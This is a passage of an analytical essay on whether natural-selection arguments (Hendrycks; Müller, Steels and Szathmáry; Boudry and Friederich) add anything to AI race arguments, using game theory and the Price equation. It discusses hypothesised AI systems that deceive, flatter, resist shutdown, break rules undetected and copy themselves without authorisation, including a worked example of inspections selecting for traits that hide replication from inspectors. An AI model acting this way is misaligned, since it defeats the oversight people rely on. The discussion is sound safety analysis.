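# Does the evolutionary analogy add explanatory power to AI race arguments?

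## Race arguments, natural selection and what an explanation must add

Companies and governments that develop artificial intelligence compete for customers, investment and military advantage. A race argument claims that this competition leads each of them to take risks that all of them would rather avoid, such as cutting safety tests short or handing decisions to AI systems that nobody can yet check. The argument can be made from incentives alone, without any reference to biology.

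Some authors add that natural selection may work on AI systems roughly as it works on plants and animals, because the systems differ from one another and developers build on the successful ones and drop the rest. In this report, the selection account is the claim that natural selection among AI systems helps to explain which traits they come to have. The worry is about selfish traits, which help an AI system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour such traits even though no developer sets out to build them.

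Opinion on this addition divides roughly three ways. Supporters think selection explains something that incentives leave unexplained. Some critics reply that people breed AI systems much as farmers breed cattle, which makes wild nature the wrong comparison. Others think the evolutionary language only restates the game theory of races in more dramatic words. (A different argument compares the training of a single AI system with the evolution of the human species, and it concerns how goals form inside one system, whereas the selection account concerns which of many systems spread.)

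### The race as a game between two labs

Suppose two labs are each about to release a new AI system. Each can be careful and finish its safety tests, or be fast and skip them. The numbers below measure how good each outcome is for a lab overall, with the risk of an accident already included.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab is careful** | lab 3, rival 3 | lab 0, rival 4 |
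| **Lab is fast** | lab 4, rival 0 | lab 1, rival 1 |

If the rival is careful, the lab gets 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If the rival is fast, the lab gets 1 by being fast and 0 by being careful. Being fast is therefore better whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both labs choose to be fast and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither lab is foolish or malicious or underestimates the danger. A promise from the rival to be careful does not help much, because a lab that believes the promise still does better by being fast.

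*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives a military version. Leaders who expect a 10 percent chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they go ahead, and a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they hold back, may accept the 10 percent risk, and their opponents may do the same. These figures are hypothetical, like those in the table, but they show how reasonable people on both sides could take a gamble that neither side likes.

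The game also shows how a fine could help. Suppose a regulator imposes a 2-point fine on any lab that skips its tests. Against a careful rival, being fast now yields 2 points and being careful yields 3. Against a fast rival, being fast yields −1 and being careful yields 0. Being careful is now the better choice in both cases, as it would be with any fine above 1 point.

The game leaves out the character of the AI systems. The labs make the choices and collect the payoffs, and the systems appear only as a product. We can work out from the table that the labs will test too little, but not whether the systems they release will be honest, flattering or hard to switch off. That requires a further premise about which systems succeed, which the selection account is supposed to supply. After describing military and corporate races as dilemmas of this sort, Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly "re-frame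 this as a general trend resulting from evolutionary dynamics" and conclude that the AIs themselves would win an AI race. That conclusion does not follow from the two-lab game alone, and there is dispute over whether the re-framing supports it or only describes it in new vocabulary.

### What natural selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions in 1970, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes as perhaps its most commonly cited summary. In the wording that writers on AI use, they are:

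- Variation: the members of a population differ in their traits.
- Retention: later members tend to resemble the earlier ones from which they descend.
- Differential fitness: different variants spread at different rates.

Fitness here means success in leaving successors and nothing more. A fit AI model need not be a good one.

Chatbots differ, for example, in how much they flatter users by telling them what they want to hear. A developer who builds a new model from an old one's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), data, code or outputs may pass on some of this tendency. A model that users like will probably also have more successors than one they dislike. A line of systems connected in this way is a lineage. A generation is one round of copying with changes, after which developers keep some variants and drop others.

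The conditions are not exact. Lewontin's 1970 version required parents and offspring to be alike in fitness, while his 1978 version required them to be alike in the trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects counterexamples to both. One of them, from the philosopher Samir Okasha, is easy to adapt to AI. Suppose flattering models have more successors on average, and successors resemble their originals on average, so that all three conditions hold. Flattery would still not spread if labs heavily retrained the successors of the popular flatterers, and the flatterers whose successors also flattered were obscure models that hardly anyone built on.

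A trait can also spread without contributing to its own spread. If the most flattering models happen to be the cheapest, and developers build on them because they are cheap, flattery will spread even though it didn't influence the developers' choice. Biologists call this hitchhiking. Godfrey-Smith does not count it as selection on the hitchhiking trait, since the trait made no difference to anyone's success. Hendrycks accepts this stricter standard in an appendix, where he requires that a trait spread partly because of what it does.

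Many things meet the looser standard. Hendrycks's own examples include scientific theories, legal systems, musical genres and car designs. If all of these evolve by natural selection, learning that AI systems do too is not very informative. We would want to know how strong the selection on AI systems is compared with everything else that shapes them.

### The Price equation

An equation that George Price published in 1970 makes that comparison possible. It splits the change in a population's average trait, from one generation to the next, into two parts:

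change in mean trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The symbols mean the following:

- z is the trait value of a member of the first generation, such as a model's flattery on a scale from 0 to 1.
- w is that member's fitness, here the number of copies that developers make of it.
- w̄ is the average of w over the whole first generation.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive if members with more of the trait leave more copies, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if there is no such tendency.
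- Δz is the difference between the trait value of a member's copies and its own.
- E is the average over the first generation, so E(wΔz) averages these differences and gives more weight to members with more copies.

The first term is the selection term and the second is the transmission term. Now take three models.

| Model | Flattery (z) | Copies (w) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 0.4 | 2 |
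| C | 0.6 | 3 |

Average flattery starts at 0.40, and the average number of copies is 2. If every copy is exact, the next generation has six members: one at 0.2, two at 0.4 and three at 0.6. Their average is 2.8/6, or about 0.467, a rise of about 0.067. The equation gives the same rise. The covariance is the average of w times z, about 0.933, minus the product of the two averages, 0.8, which is about 0.133. Dividing by the average number of copies, 2, gives about 0.067. The transmission term is zero because the copies are exact.

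Suppose the developers notice the problem and use training to reduce flattery by 0.05 in every copy. Δz is then −0.05 for all three models, so the transmission term is −0.05. Average flattery still rises by about 0.017 because the developers made more copies of the more flattering models. To keep the average from rising, they would have to remove about 0.067 from each copy. Removing 0.10 would lower the average by about 0.033.

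The second term covers the effects of engineering, including retraining, data filtering and anything else that makes a copy differ systematically from its original. This term is usually close to zero in biology, because cells replicate DNA faithfully and mutations are undirected, whereas most of the work in AI development consists of changing the copy.

People can also affect the first term, by deciding which models to copy. The covariance would be 0.133 whether users drifted towards model C without noticing that it flattered them or a company wanted a flatterer and picked C on purpose. The first case is blind selection, in which no one with foresight decides which variants get copied. The second is domestication, in which people control the copying. The difference matters a great deal to anyone worried about losing control of AI, but the equation doesn't capture it.

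Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, shows how easily an observer can mistake one term for the other. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each learning from five singers in the previous generation, and tracked how complex their songs were. In the first run, simple songs attracted more learners, who copied them accurately on average. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but slightly simplified what they heard. In the third, learners preferred singers of complex songs but forgot so much that their own songs came out simpler. Average complexity fell in all three runs, and the three graphs look almost identical. Selection caused the fall in the first run, was absent from the second, and favored complex songs in the third.

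Something similar could easily happen with AI. If flattery rises over several releases, that may be because developers built on the more flattering models, or because each lab trained its new model on users' ratings and users rate flattery highly. A rising trend on its own is therefore weak evidence for the selection account. Telling the two apart requires measuring which models had successors and how much each successor differed from its predecessor. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* separates the same two effects in the things that people copy and modify in such systems, so researchers can at least apply the method to human artefacts.

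One difficulty is deciding what counts as a parent. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the equation by assigning each offspring to exactly one parent. Sexual reproduction can be made to fit by counting successful gametes as the offspring. It is less clear how to assign a parent to an AI model that learned from the outputs of a dozen others and from a large part of the internet. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* also finds that the equation's assumptions about parents and offspring limit its scope. Nettle warns that in cultural cases, fitness may become hard to define once everyone influences everyone else. I expect AI lineages to fall in between, since a new version of an existing model has an obvious main parent but a model with entirely new weights may not.

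The equation follows from the definitions of its terms and holds for any population to which they apply, so it can't be wrong about AI or forecast anything about it. Critics whom Gardner discusses compare it to the footballer's remark that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that someone still learning the game needs to know exactly that, and that the equation is valuable as a definition of selection. The philosopher Jun Otsuka objects that anyone using the equation to predict a change would already need to know the change, so he denies that it is explanatory. Both points seem right for AI. The equation gives an orderly description of the change, but it doesn't explain why model C had three copies. Users may have liked the model, or a rushed lab may have reused whatever was selling, and in the second case the race argument already provides the explanation.

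### Three ways to use evolution

Writers use evolution in at least three ways when discussing AI, and an objection to one often does not apply to the others.

The weakest use is a loose comparison. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males, and cuckoos trick other birds into raising their young, so competing AI systems may turn out ruthless or deceptive too. This is an argument from analogy, which reasons that if two things are alike in some known respects and one has a further feature, the other probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out conditions that the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed for such arguments. Two of these conditions are that the known similarities must bear causally on the further feature and that no known difference may break that causal connection. Infanticide spread among lions because males who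 did it left more offspring, and no one controlled which lions bred. People often do control which AI systems are copied. Because this difference bears directly on the causal connection, examples from nature cannot settle much until we know how much control people have. Darwin drew his own analogy from the breeding of domestic animals to selection in nature, but wrote in 1860 that it made his hypothesis probable only "in some very slight degree". He rested his case on the facts that the hypothesis could explain.

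A stronger use of the analogy relies on shared mathematics. Hesse called an analogy formal when the same formal theory fits two subjects. For example, the voltage across a wire equals the current times a constant, and the pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow times a constant. An engineer can carry a calculation from one to the other, but would learn nothing from this about what electricity is or why a particular pipe burst. The Price equation and the replicator equation connect AI with biology in the same way, and the replicator equation also connects biology with game theory.

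The strongest use of evolution claims that AI systems are literally a population under selection, as bacteria are, so there is no analogy to criticise. Hendrycks mostly argues this way, reasoning that Darwin's logic never depended on genes. Hesse's conditions don't apply to a literal claim, but it requires more proof. Its defenders have to show that particular traits themselves cause a model to have more successors, and that retraining does not wipe out the effect.

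### Three tests of explanatory power

According to the philosopher Woodward (1997), a good explanation lets people work out how an outcome would have differed under different conditions, as well as showing that the outcome was to be expected. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine an idealised experiment in which someone changes the supposed cause and leaves alone everything else that could affect the result. The fine in the two-lab game is a small example, since it shows how the labs' choices depend on their payoffs.

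The same idea can separate the race argument from the selection account. If one lab has the whole market, there is no race. But flattery can still spread through its products if the lab offers many variants of its model and builds each new version on those that users return to most often. If two labs compete but each builds a single system with no successors, there is a race, with the neglect of safety that goes with it, but no selection among AI systems. The two claims are therefore distinct in principle, though in practice selection may contribute nothing once the race is taken into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes Michael Strevens's theory, on which an explanation should omit every premise that isn't needed to derive the outcome. On that theory, the evolutionary premise should be dropped if the traits that people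 fear follow from incentives alone.

Three tests follow from this.

1. Does the selection account predict traits that the race argument does not?
2. Does it lead to different measures?
3. Could evidence count against it?

The race argument predicts more than its critics sometimes allow. Given that buyers want cheap and capable systems, it predicts that labs will supply them. It also predicts that these systems will have faults, because labs in a hurry test less. But it gives no reason to expect one harmless-looking fault to become more common than another. The selection account does, because faults that help a model gain successors should accumulate over the generations, unlike faults that make no difference to copying. The cases that best distinguish the two accounts are therefore unintended traits, which spread although no developer, buyer or regulator set out to produce them. Flattery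 that a lab adds because it sells doesn't qualify, since the lab's incentives fully explain it.

The race argument supports changing the payoffs through fines, treaties or inspections. Hendrycks thinks that coordination on a large enough scale could thwart natural selection as well. If ending the race would also end the selection, the selection account may make the task look more urgent without changing it. But the example of the lab with no rival suggests that ending the race might not be enough. Someone would also have to watch which models become the basis for later ones and check whether corrections in training keep up with selection. In the flattery example, a developer who looked only at individual copies would see an improvement of 0.05 in each and be satisfied, but the selection term shows that the correction had to exceed 0.067.

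Evolutionary explanations have failed the test of evidence more often than the other tests. In 1979 Lewontin and Stephen Jay Gould attacked biologists who accepted a story about a trait's origin merely because it was plausible, and "just-so stories" about AI are at least as easy to write. Such explanations can also be circular. If "fit" only means "widely copied", then the fittest models spread by definition, and no finding could show otherwise. Working biologists avoid this by estimating fitness from one period and using the estimate to project what happens in a later one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on selection explains. AI researchers could do the same by measuring a trait in one set of models, estimating how strongly it affects which models developers build on, and predicting how common it will be a few generations later. The selection account would be weaker if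 the trait had no effect on copying, or if retraining regularly outweighed its effect.

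## The case that natural selection shapes AI systems

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, published the best-known case that natural selection shapes AI systems. He argues that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise decide which systems survive. He also argues that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. From these premises, he concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

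The premises reinforce each other because selfish systems are more likely to take control away from people, and selfish traits spread more easily once people have less control. Hendrycks also thinks careful developers can't solve the problem by themselves, because if they build unselfish systems, other developers will build less scrupulous ones that win more customers.

Hendrycks regards natural selection itself as "assured given basic conditions", so only its strength is in doubt. He argues that selection will be strong if AI systems adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, or if economic or military competition is intense. Strength does seem to be what matters, but Lewontin's conditions don't determine it. Meeting them implies at most that the selection term in the Price equation is not zero. For selection to dominate, that term must outweigh the effect of the changes developers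 make to each copy, and Hendrycks estimates neither.

### Fitting Lewontin's conditions to AI

Selection needs a population to work on, which it would not have if a single AI suddenly outstripped everything else, as in many older scenarios. Hendrycks expects many systems, because AI improves gradually and customers want different things. Armies want systems for defence, companies want systems that raise profits, and individuals adapt a general assistant to their own needs. He adds that several models together usually give more accurate answers than one, so even a single user has a reason to run several. This seems to provide enough variation, but a customised assistant that nobody copies or learns from adds to it without affecting later generations.

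AI systems don't have offspring in the ordinary sense, but for Hendrycks, retention requires only that later systems resemble earlier ones. This can happen when a developer adjusts an existing model, or when one AI designs another, produces its training data or serves as an example for it to imitate. Even a developer who trains a model from scratch usually reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.

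He compares AI systems to ideas. People don't copy an idea the way a cell copies its DNA, yet modern chemistry descends in many respects from alchemy. The Price equation likewise requires similarity between successive versions, but not reproduction. A lineage can continue even through very fast change, as long as each version resembles the one before it.

This standard is easy to meet, so meeting it shows little. Suppose a model flatters its users because of something in its training data. A new model trained from scratch on the same data may well flatter them too. But if the flattery came from a final round of training that the developer has since dropped, the new model may resemble the old one in many other ways without flattering users. Selection can accumulate only the traits that successors inherit, so someone has to check separately whether each trait is retained.

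For differential fitness, Hendrycks lists several traits that could help a system spread:

- being useful to its users
- appearing more useful than it is
- being hard to switch off
- gaining influence and resources

The race argument already predicts that AI systems will be useful, because buyers want useful systems. Selection is more interesting where it favors traits that buyers would avoid if they could. Hendrycks imagines two systems, one easy to deactivate and the other so integrated into a company's daily operations that removing it would be disruptive. The company is more likely to drop the first. Over time, the systems still in use will tend to be the ones that are hard to remove, even if no manager wanted that.

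Systems that only seem useful could spread in a similar way. People reward an AI for answers they believe are true, so an AI that could correct their mistakes may be rewarded more for confirming them. When customers or developers drop the franker model and build on the more agreeable one, this becomes selection among systems as well as an effect of training on users' ratings.

### Selfishness without intent

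When Hendrycks calls AI systems selfish, he is describing their behaviour, not their motives. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, is selfish in the same sense. It first infects an ant and makes it climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it, but the fluke has no plan and no ill will towards the ant.

In an appendix, Hendrycks makes his definition of selfishness more precise by asking which information spreads. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual, but it shares much of its genetic information with the rest of the hive, and its death helps that information survive. By the same reasoning, he counts an AI as selfish if it makes sacrifices for similar AIs and none for humans. A selfish system therefore need not preserve itself or seek power. Doing either can reduce the spread of its information, for instance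 if it hoards resources that similar systems would have used better.

The definition avoids the question of whether machines want things, but it is broad. Hendrycks applies it to a system that takes over a task and leaves people without work, a chatbot so charming that users would protest its withdrawal, and a chatbot that pleads with people not to turn it off. Ordinary incentives explain the spread of the first system, because employers buy it to replace labour. The third system's pleading is a better candidate for an unintended trait, as long as no one designed it to keep customers.

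In Hendrycks's best-known example, some companies tell their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) never to break the law, while others say only "don't get caught breaking the law". He expects the agents with the looser instruction to outcompete the others because they have more options.

For example, suppose an agent that always obeys the law earns its company 100 a year. A second agent has the same abilities, but five times a year it can also gain 4 by breaking a rule. If regulators detect one breach in ten and fine the company 20, each breach brings in 4 and costs 2 on average, so the second agent earns 110. If the fine is 60, each breach costs 6 on average, so the second agent does better to obey the law and also earns 100. The option to break rules therefore helps an agent where enforcement is weak and makes no difference where it is strong, though the agent could do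 worse if it misjudged the odds or if customers came to distrust it.

In this version, however, the less responsible companies more or less ask for the lawbreaking by choosing the looser instruction, so the race argument explains it without evolution. In his summary, Hendrycks gives another version that does need selection. Companies see only whether an agent gets results, so they copy the agents with the best results. If some of these agents succeed by breaking rules undetected, the companies will copy the rule-breaking too. That could happen even if every company sincerely wanted honest agents.

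### Why cooperation might not protect people

Evolution also produces cooperation. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for companions that have failed to feed, and worker ants serve their colony without having offspring. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms biologists use to explain such behaviour and argues that none of them would reliably protect humans from AI.

An animal may help another that is likely to return the favour (direct reciprocity), or help to earn a good reputation that leads others to help it later (indirect reciprocity). Both depend on the other party having something to offer. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity could work while AI systems are about as capable as people, but he thinks far more capable systems would have as little reason to cooperate with humans as humans have to cooperate with ravens. These systems might reciprocate with each other and leave people out.

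Kin selection favours helping relatives because they probably carry the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the condition in 1964:

r > c/b

Here r is the relatedness of the two animals, c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the recipient. For full siblings r is one half, so helping spreads if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Hendrycks writes the inequality the other way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. Humans and AI systems share no ancestry, so r is near zero and hardly any benefit to a human would be large enough for helping to spread. Two copies of the same model are as alike as identical twins. If kin selection did operate among AI systems, it would lead them to favour one another.

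Group selection can favour individuals who sacrifice for their group, because groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. But it protects only members who contribute. If humans slowed down a group of AI systems, groups without humans would do better. Cooperation inside a group can also coexist with hostility to outsiders, as in chimpanzees, which help their own troop and attack neighbouring troops.

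Hendrycks also considers the hope that highly intelligent systems might reason their way to morality. For that to keep people safe, the systems would have to be able to discover moral truths through reason, those truths would have to be good for humans, and the systems would have to act on them. He accepts that all of this may be true, but he would not risk humanity's future on it.

These arguments mostly concern a late stage, when AI systems no longer rely on people for electricity, hardware or copying. Until then, people have much to offer AI systems and can refuse to copy one that treats them badly. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that humans "would initially select AIs that were cooperative", and they expect this to end only when AI systems run most processes and deal mainly with each other. The failure of reciprocity and kinship would make a loss of control much worse, but it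 gives no reason to think that people will lose control.

### Evidence from the history of AI

Hendrycks's main historical evidence is that successful AI designs have become harder to understand. In 1997 IBM's chess program Deep Blue defeated world champion Garry Kasparov by searching more than 200 million moves a second. It was a symbolic program, which followed explicit rules that people could read and check. AlphaZero, a system from the 2010s, used deep learning, in which a network of artificial neurons learns from experience. Starting with only the rules of chess, it played against itself and was beating typical human players within two hours. AlphaZero could also master Go, whereas Deep Blue could play only chess, but no one could directly read AlphaZero's reasons for a move.

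Hendrycks sees this pair as part of a longer trend toward less human oversight. Developers first wrote the rules by hand, then specified only the features a program should look for, then let programs learn the features, and finally let them learn without supervision. He also points out that within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb, although its makers had tried to prevent such answers.

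AI systems have become less transparent, but it isn't clear that selection explains this. Researchers adopted deep learning because it worked better, knowing that it was harder to inspect. Hendrycks writes that "we have voluntarily given up this control" in order to compete, which is the race argument. Nobody preferred AlphaZero because it was opaque. Its opacity came with its performance, so by the standard in Hendrycks's appendix this is hitchhiking. It would be selection for opacity itself if opacity helped systems spread by hiding their faults from customers. That is plausible, but comparing a few famous designs can't show it. The bomb instructions are even weaker evidence, because ChatGPT learned them from text on the internet and they don't show which models had successors.

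### Evolution inside the AI race

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues later in 2023, makes the argument in its chapter on the AI race. The chapter covers military competition first, then competition between companies. One of its examples is the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode in rear collisions. Ford planned to design and build the car in only 25 months to meet foreign competition. A section called "Evolutionary Pressures" follows.

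This order presents the race as driving selection, since rivalry determines which systems companies copy, and that copying determines what the systems become. The competitors also change, from states and firms in the military and corporate parts to AI systems in the evolutionary part, where they compete with each other and eventually with people.

The arrangement makes it hard to tell which conclusions depend on evolution. To show that humans have only "nominal influence" over the selection of AI systems, Hendrycks and colleagues recount how OpenAI, founded as a non-profit in 2015, adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 because it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which also came to believe that it had to sell products. But these pressures acted on companies, and the race argument explains them without evolution.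 The story does suggest that the people who choose among AI systems may be unable to make the choices they would prefer.

Recommendation algorithms are a better example. Social media and streaming companies keep and refine the formats that hold people's attention and drop the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result "survival of the most addictive". A company may want only longer viewing times, and addictive formats spread because they produce them. But the addiction may not stay unintended, because a company that notices it and carries on has in effect chosen it.

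The chapter also contains a fictional story about an economy that AI systems gradually take over. People keep copying whichever models perform best and so "unwittingly propagate selfish traits", including tendencies to deceive and to resist being shut down. The race argument differs from this story because it does not require anyone to be mistaken about what they are copying. The chapter proposes safety regulation, records of training data, human oversight of important decisions and international coordination, among other remedies. None of these depends on the evolutionary argument, so someone who accepted only the race argument could support them all.

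### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, presents a version of the argument that relies less on races. The paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, is about AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves evolve. The three researchers think such systems may soon emerge from current work on agents, robots and generative AI.

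They distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction, which makes it domestication. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems spread in an open environment, and whatever helps them spread becomes more common. This is blind selection, and it would act on feral systems, which copy themselves outside human control.

Breeding of this kind already happens. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several examples. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt improve the instructions people give language models by varying them and keeping the versions that work best. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations, and some of them rediscovered central ideas of machine learning. In such work, developers chose which variants to keep, either directly or through benchmarks.

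Selfishness is the default in an ecosystem because no one is there to reward anything else. A dairy farmer breeds from the cows that give the most milk, so a cow that stole its neighbours' feed but gave less milk would gain no breeding advantage. In an open environment, the only measure of success is how many copies a program leaves. A program that uses another program's memory and computing time to copy itself can leave more copies than one that uses only its own. Drawing on decades of experiments with evolving computer programs, Müller and colleagues report that selfish replication in such settings reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation.

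But a program that cheats other programs does not necessarily harm people, so Müller and colleagues use a further argument, about shared resources, to connect selfish AI systems to a threat to humanity. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, states in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that an efficient self-replicating system will "sooner or later" divert resources that humans need to survive.

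This argument relies heavily on exponential growth. Suppose a population of AI systems uses a millionth of the world's electricity and doubles its use every year. After ten years it would still use only about a thousandth, but after twenty it would need all of it. Selection is a further reason to expect that restraint would not last, since variants that stopped growing would make up a shrinking share of the population as others continued to grow.

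The weak point of the resource argument is its assumption that growth can continue without human help. An AI system cannot use electricity without chips to run on, and people build the chips, the data centres and the power stations. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems still depend on humans for maintenance. While that remains true, people could stop the growth by withholding these resources, unless the systems could deceive them or take what they needed. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that can already obtain hardware without permission.

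Müller and colleagues conclude that evolvable AI could become dangerous well before it matched human abilities, and they note that current chatbots can already exploit people's desire for affection and attention. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of infected mammals in ways that help it spread. They also mention cyanobacteria, which filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life, without any intention of harming them. Rabies is good evidence that manipulation doesn't require intelligence. But the virus acquired its abilities through a long history of copying itself in hosts that could not choose whether to carry it, so it provides little evidence about how soon an AI system could acquire similar ones.

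Müller and colleagues consider the breeder scenario the less dangerous of the two, but not safe. Farm animals became easier to manage as people bred them for milk or meat, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which may make them harder to control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks AI is still firmly domesticated. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) reply that breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

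They also describe how breeding could give way to an ecosystem. A system that deceives people gains leverage over them, especially if it can act on its own, and it may use that leverage to acquire further abilities, including making varied copies of itself. They cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions, and others in which they copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. Müller and colleagues say that evolution did not produce these abilities. The experiments show that AI systems can do some of the copying that an ecosystem requires, but not that copies outside human control have begun to differ, compete and pass on their advantages.

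### Whether this is a major transition

The article's boldest suggestion is that evolvable AI could bring about a new major transition in evolution. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith popularized this term in 1995 for changes in how living things store information or combine into larger units, such as the arrival of DNA or the shift from single-celled to many-celled organisms. Biologists count only seven or eight in nearly four billion years.

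Müller and colleagues see early signs of another major transition in AI. Systems are becoming more complex, new training methods change how they handle information, and teams of agents are starting to work as larger units. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the biologist Rob Brooks doubts that this is enough evidence, because similar changes also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. He would count an entirely new realm of intelligent life as a major transition, and perhaps also a partnership between humans and machines so close that the two formed a new kind of individual.

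Müller and colleagues concede part of this, noting that AI systems depend on humans for maintenance and have not yet begun to evolve in an open-ended way, since developers decide where and how to deploy them. Even if Brooks's doubt is justified, selection could still spread flattery or resistance to being switched off through AI systems without anything as momentous as the origin of DNA.

### What competition alone would not explain

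Both Hendrycks and Müller's group claim that selection can explain how harmful traits become common when nobody wants them, because faults that help a system win users, hide what it does or resist removal spread further than other faults.

The selection account also competes with an older explanation of selfish AI that doesn't depend on races. According to this explanation, called instrumental convergence, an AI with almost any goal would have reason to stay in operation and gain resources, because both help it achieve the goal. Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Selection doesn't require a system that pursues goals and can work out how to achieve them, since a system that is hard to remove will outlast others even if it has no idea why. Hendrycks believes that this lets us predict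 some basic traits of future AI without knowing how it will work inside, much as people predicted eclipses before they understood gravity.

Müller and colleagues also claim, according to the statement from Szathmáry's institute, that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help systems escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 1,000 systems could copy themselves without permission, and 10 of them have a trait that hides this ability from inspectors. An inspection removes 99 percent of the other 990 and none of the 10. About 10 of each kind remain, so the share with the trait has risen from 1 percent to about half. If the survivors multiply equally and the inspectors repeat the test, about 99 percent of the remaining systems will have the trait.

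This result requires that the hidden trait already exists, that copies inherit it and that the survivors can multiply. If people stopped all copying after the first inspection, 20 systems would remain instead of 1,000. The result does not require a race between developers, and it would hold even if every inspector were honest and careful.

The two accounts differ on how much the danger depends on competition. In Hendrycks's optimistic story, one trustworthy lab dominates the market and its intentions shape nearly all advanced AI. He treats competition as the main source of selection, and one of his central recommendations is that companies and countries cooperate to end it. Müller and colleagues worry about any system that can copy itself with differences that later copies inherit, regardless of who built it or how competitive the market is. Hendrycks's view implies that a world with a single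 careful developer would be safer, but on Müller and colleagues' view it could still be dangerous if that developer didn't fully control copying.

Müller and colleagues therefore want people to approve each act of replication, keep records of where a model's components came from and review the merging of one model with another. They also want routine tests that make deception a disadvantage. A treaty against racing would not include these measures by default. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but object that regulators have no measurable way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need such controls. They propose assessing not only the model but also whether the system of agents around it can evolve.

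## The case that AI is bred, not wild

Müller and colleagues fear that breeding will give way to an ecosystem that nobody controls. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, think that for now people control which AI systems have successors, so AI is more like livestock than wildlife. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions but deny that selfish AI follows.

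### Two meanings of natural selection

Their main charge against Hendrycks is equivocation, which means using a term in two senses in the course of one argument. Stripped down, his argument runs like this:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection acts on them.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. AI systems will therefore tend to become selfish.

In step 1, natural selection means any process that meets Lewontin's conditions. The evidence for step 2 comes from lions, cuckoos and liver flukes, which evolved without anyone deciding which of them would breed. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds became meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. So step 2 is false if it covers dogs, and if it covers only selection that nobody directs, step 1 isn't enough to show that it applies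 to AI.

Suppose half the dogs in a population are aggressive and puppies take after their parents. In the wild, an aggressive dog might raise three puppies on average and a gentle one two, so 60 percent of the next generation would be aggressive. A breeder might allow aggressive dogs one puppy each and gentle dogs three, and the share would fall to 25 percent. The Price equation describes both cases, with a positive covariance between aggression and number of puppies in the first and a negative one in the second. To predict the sign, we need to know who or what decides which dogs breed, and by what standard.

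Breeders sometimes select for aggression, as they do with fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that a domesticated AI system is not necessarily safe. If an army selected AI weapons for lethality, the weapons would be fully domesticated and very dangerous. But the army's goals would explain the danger without any appeal to evolution.

Boudry and Friederich make the same point about explanation with cocker spaniels. People breed more of these dogs because they like floppy ears. Saying that the dogs' genes manipulate people into doing so by producing floppy ears isn't strictly wrong, but it adds nothing to that explanation. They think that talk of selfish replicators becomes useful mainly where no one is selecting on purpose.

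Müller, Steels and Szathmáry tried to challenge this with cannabis, asking who controlled whom when growers bred it for a stronger drug. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that this is only the familiar problem of addiction, in which a seller profits from a buyer's weakness. That seems right for the growers, who knew what they were breeding. But cannabis, unlike the spaniel, can alter the preferences of the people who choose it. A buyer may end up wanting something they would have refused at the start, which we could not predict from everyone's initial preferences.

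### Where AI development lies in Darwinian space

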